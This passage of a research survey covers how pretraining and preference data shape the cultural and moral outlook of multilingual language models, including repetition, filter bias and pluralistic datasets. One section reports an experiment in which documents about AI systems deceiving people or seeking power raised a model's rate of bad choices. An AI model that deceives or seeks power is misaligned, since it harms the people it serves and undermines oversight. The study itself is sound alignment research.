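The formula gives all text in a language the same weight. If the 100 million curated tokens are 1% of the text in their language, they remain 1% of the model's training data in that language, and the model trains on any machine-translated spam as many times as on the curated text. To favor the curated text, a developer has to treat it as a separate source and set its weight directly.

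### How often a model can reread the same text

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a text were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, and that further passes added less and less. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied repetition across languages as part of a project with 774 training experiments. In their formula, if a model sees *D* tokens from a source that has only *U* different ones, these are worth

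*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ]

tokens of new text, where λ sets how quickly repetition loses value. With an invented λ of 0.1, four passes over the 100 million tokens would be worth about 359 million new ones and 15 passes about 853 million. No number of passes would be worth more than 1.1 billion.

Recent work does not give a fixed limit on how many times training text can usefully be repeated. German models in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) were still improving after seven passes over a small, strictly filtered collection. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), predictions of model performance were least accurate for languages whose available text was repeated many times in training. Accounting for repetition cut the average prediction error for a larger model from 0.316 to 0.173. All of these studies measure how well models predict text or perform on tests,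 so they don't show how many passes a model needs to pick up a point of view.

Repeating a small source does little in a very long training run. Four passes would bring the collection to about 0.002% of 22 trillion tokens, and reaching 1% would take 2,200 passes. In one set of experiments in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), changing 0.001% of the training data generally had no measurable effect on the model. The absolute amount of text may matter as well as the share, but a developer with a small collection would probably do better to use it late in training. Four passes would make up 0.8% of a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

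### What quality filters discard

Many quality filters score pages by how closely they resemble writing that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles. A transcribed conversation may score badly because the speakers repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished. A village newsletter may score badly because its spelling follows the local dialect. These traits don't make the content less worth learning. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2022 research by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of popular web pages tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

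A small difference in average scores can cause a strict filter to remove most of a group's writing. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a filter keeps the top tenth of ordinary pages. If local writing scores half a standard deviation lower on average, the filter keeps less than 4% of it.

The best measurements concern African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find it in 12 mostly English corpora. One of these, C4, comes in two versions, one of them filtered with a block list of offensive words. By their counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier labeled as African American Language. Some of the removed text was offensive, but annotators who spoke the variety judged that about a quarter of the sampled texts that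 remained reinforced stereotypes.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters on web pages, and 13 gave higher scores to mainstream white American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, so the choice of examples does not fully explain the bias. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations higher than song lyrics and tweets in the same variety. But such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

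These figures are approximate because they depend on a classifier. Even among the texts it labeled most confidently, the annotators found recognizable features of the variety in fewer than half. No comparable study seems to exist of filters in small languages, where a filter trained on translated English examples could do more damage.

Strict filtering may not always be necessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the rules of RefinedWeb, a well-known English corpus, keep only 13% of the text, yet the paper's models tolerated "low-quality" text surprisingly well. In the German experiments, however, several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection beat one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one. If native speakers have already checked a collection, a developer can avoid the problem by exempting it from the general filter.

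### Pretraining text and values

The clearest evidence that a small part of the pretraining text can change a model's choices comes from an experiment about AI rather than culture. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For one model, they added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations, and for another, a similar amount about AI systems that deceived people or sought power. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad option.

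| Model | Bad choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| With 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% |
| With 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The good examples also reduced bad choices from 40% to 6% in scenarios for which the team had written no documents. The effect remained after both models received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which supports using a small collection late.

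However, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was also better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a fault more easily if pretraining included many examples of it. So the lasting effect of pretraining text can be the opposite of its initial effect.

The training text was also very concentrated, because the team generated about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, all showing the same kind of choice. A real collection of novels, letters and conversations would contain much less about any one moral question, and its writers would disagree. Such a collection might teach a model the range of opinions in a society without changing which one the model gives by default.

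Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, examined a different value, compassion for animals. They started with a Llama model trained on 3,000 generated documents about it, which scored 60.2% on 30 English questions. The score fell to 35.7% after further training on general helpful answers, but did not change significantly after training on programming tasks instead (65.2%). The model trained on helpful answers also did much worse than the one trained on programming when the questions were in other languages, although all the post-training was in English. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used so few questions and a single model, and the comparison does not show how much of the original score came from the 3,000 documents. But it shows that post-training can weaken a value even when the training data contains no arguments against it.

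Other evidence on the two stages is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which behavior learned in pretraining was hard to remove later. *Value Drifts* (2025), by contrast, found that the first part of post-training, in which models imitate example answers, generally sets a model's values, and that later training on people's preferences rarely changes them. Both results could hold if post-training replaces behavior only in the kinds of conversation it covers. Tice and colleagues note that their safety examples mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests rather than with AI seeking power, which may be why so much of the earlier effect survived.

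The evidence on political opinions is only correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in training data with those of models on a range of policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. In the one model family with complete public data, the imitation-stage data contained stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of eight issues. Something else could have shaped both the data and the models' answers, so an experiment would be more convincing.

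No published experiment appears to have tested whether native text from one culture still shapes a model's moral outlook after post-training. Researchers could pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes native essays and conversations from one society, then give both the same post-training. They would have to test both models on dilemmas that divide people within that society as well as on those that separate it from others. The Norwegian comparison of native and translated text had a similar design, but it tested idioms and knowledge.

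### How preference data narrows answers

Much post-training data has little to do with culture. *The Culture Funnel* used a language model to label samples from widely used datasets and found explicitly cultural content in 65% of the pretraining documents. The figure was 12% for prompts in an instruction dataset, 18% in a preference dataset and under 1% in a reasoning dataset. The labels are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The pretraining sample also deliberately gave small languages extra weight. Much of the drop comes from mathematics and programming, which dominate the later datasets. By contrast, 68% of the prompts had cultural content in a dataset that volunteers wrote in many languages.

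Preference training can also suppress minority opinions directly. Suppose annotators compare two replies to someone whose brother owes him money. Seventy percent prefer the reply that tells him to demand repayment, and 30% prefer the one that tells him to let it go. If training rewards whichever reply is more popular, the reward is highest when the model always advises him to demand the money, and the minority view disappears from its answers. If the annotators all come from one country, the model will also apply that country's majority view to users everywhere else.

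In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the mix of opinions in training examples affects a model's answers. They used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples from both groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. With all five training sequences they tried, the models' answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the examples. Answers to other questions shifted in the same direction, but less. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, though their answers still followed the mix of opinions in training.

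How easily the imbalance could be undone depended on the training method. Training a model to imitate a second set of examples, split about evenly between the groups, restored the balance. A popular method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left much of the original leaning in place unless the new data clearly favored the other group. A company that first trains a model to imitate one group's answers may therefore be unable to correct the imbalance with balanced preference data. The experiment reduced each group to its majority answer, so it doesn't show what happens to dissenting views within a group.

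### Preferences from five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier step, the answers that annotators choose from. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday requests, and the team had selected some of the answers to express opposing values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 models covered only about 41% of these preferences, mostly because the models favored secular values and self-expression over tradition and security.

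This limits what a model can learn from preference data. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, one reader may want a reply that draws on religious faith and another may want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the first reader's choice can't show a preference for a religious one. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. When they asked the model for four answers with diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60%.

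Deliberately varying the candidate answers made preferences much easier to learn. The team tried to train models toward traditional, secular and other values, using either ordinary or varied candidates. With ordinary candidates, another model rated the retrained versions little better than the originals at expressing the chosen value. With varied candidates, it picked the retrained versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The same model had selected the preferred answers for training, so this tests whether a preference can be learned, but not whether people in Brazil or India would recognize their own views in the retrained models' answers.

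The team then used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, with about 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English. An older dataset that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison had 115 annotators and was entirely in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so developers can see where people disagreed instead of a single winning answer.

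A model still wrote the candidate answers, so people could choose only among views it was able to express. The reasons they wrote, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, may be more independent of the model than their choices. None of the languages is small, and people who speak only Gujarati or Santali could not have taken part in their own language.

### Instructions based on Indian Wikipedias

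The second dataset, *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), covers smaller languages but relies more on generated text. It has 9.5 million training examples in English and 13 South Asian languages, including Assamese, Odia and Nepali. About 7.3 million are reasoning exercises, which the team translated from English because it judged that mathematics and logic depend little on culture. Most of the rest are questions and answers that Qwen3, a Chinese model, wrote from Wikipedia pages in the target languages. About 374,000 of these, or 4% of the whole dataset, are based on articles about Indian festivals, food, arts and religious practices.

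Chitale and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on UPDESH and compared it with versions trained on other datasets, using questions about everyday life in India. GPT-4o chose the better answer in nearly 92,000 comparisons. The version trained on shorter passages came first with a rating of 1,696, followed by one trained on IndicAlign, an older Indian collection, with 1,659 and the standard UPDESH version with 1,607. Versions trained on two mostly translated collections scored far lower.

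The ranking does not clearly show that the Wikipedia-based examples caused the improvement. A model trained on them alone won 52% of its comparisons, against 46% for one trained on the translated exercises alone, but received the lower rating. GPT-4o's judgments on cultural questions are also doubtful. When Chitale and colleagues compared its assessments of the data with those of native speakers, the two agreed only 45% to 60% of the time on matters such as fluency. The team also warns that Wikipedia may describe urban customs better than those of rural or minority communities.

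### One model or several

Developers could try to preserve different perspectives in one model or train several models on separate corpora. The two options may require similar amounts of computing power. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages equally well requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text, which together require about 3.8 times the computing power. If that holds when going from one language to four, training one model for four languages takes almost as much computing power as training four separate ones. The main saving is in text, since each language needs about 32% less when the model also learns from the others.

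That saving matters most for small languages. Using models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues found that adapting a multilingual model gave better predictions than starting from scratch until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. HPLT 3.0 has about a billion tokens of Maltese, so reaching even the lower figure would take about 144 passes through that text. This is why a model for a small language usually starts from a large existing one, as the Yiddish model started from Llama. It gains capability but inherits some of the original model's outlook.

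Models trained from scratch on old text are more completely separated from modern text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained only on Polish from before 1918. When the developers prompted one with a newspaper phrase of the time about Jews in Galicia, it produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A neutral opening produced a birth notice. A model of pre-modern Chinese in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. The outputs of such models can differ from those of modern ones because their training text contains different prejudices as well as different knowledge.

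It is less clear whose opinions these models express. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model trained on a period's texts may not capture how people thought at the time, partly because only some of them left writing. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asks a model trained on English from before 1930 for moral verdicts on old survey questions, and people try to predict its answers. This task does not test how closely the verdicts match what the public believed in 1930.

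Models from different developers are not necessarily independent either. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), all 20 models tested, including Chinese ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found instead that models reflect their creators' values, and suggests that post-training may be the cause. Models can also pick up opinions from each other. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models trained on the output of a larger model from a different family adopted its political leaning, even when the training contained no explicit opinion questions.

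Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four different answers produced better training data than sampling answers independently from 21 models. A single model may therefore be able to produce many perspectives that don't normally appear in its answers. But all of them would come from one set of parameters, and an error in those parameters could affect every perspective.

Several models trained separately may have an advantage over a single model in the long run. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models, pooled what they wrote, and divided it among them again for the next round. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds four models predicted real Wikipedia text better on average. The advantage remained when the researchers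 added 10% original text each round. The models all started as copies of one model and received random slices of text, so the experiment tested whether separation slows the general decline, not whether cultural differences survive.

A compromise would be to share the expensive part of pretraining and let communities control the last stage of pretraining and the post-training for their own versions. The 100-million-token collection could then make up nearly 1% of that last stage, and its contributors could help decide which answers to reward. The versions would still share errors from their common training, so they would amount to fewer independent sources than there are versions.
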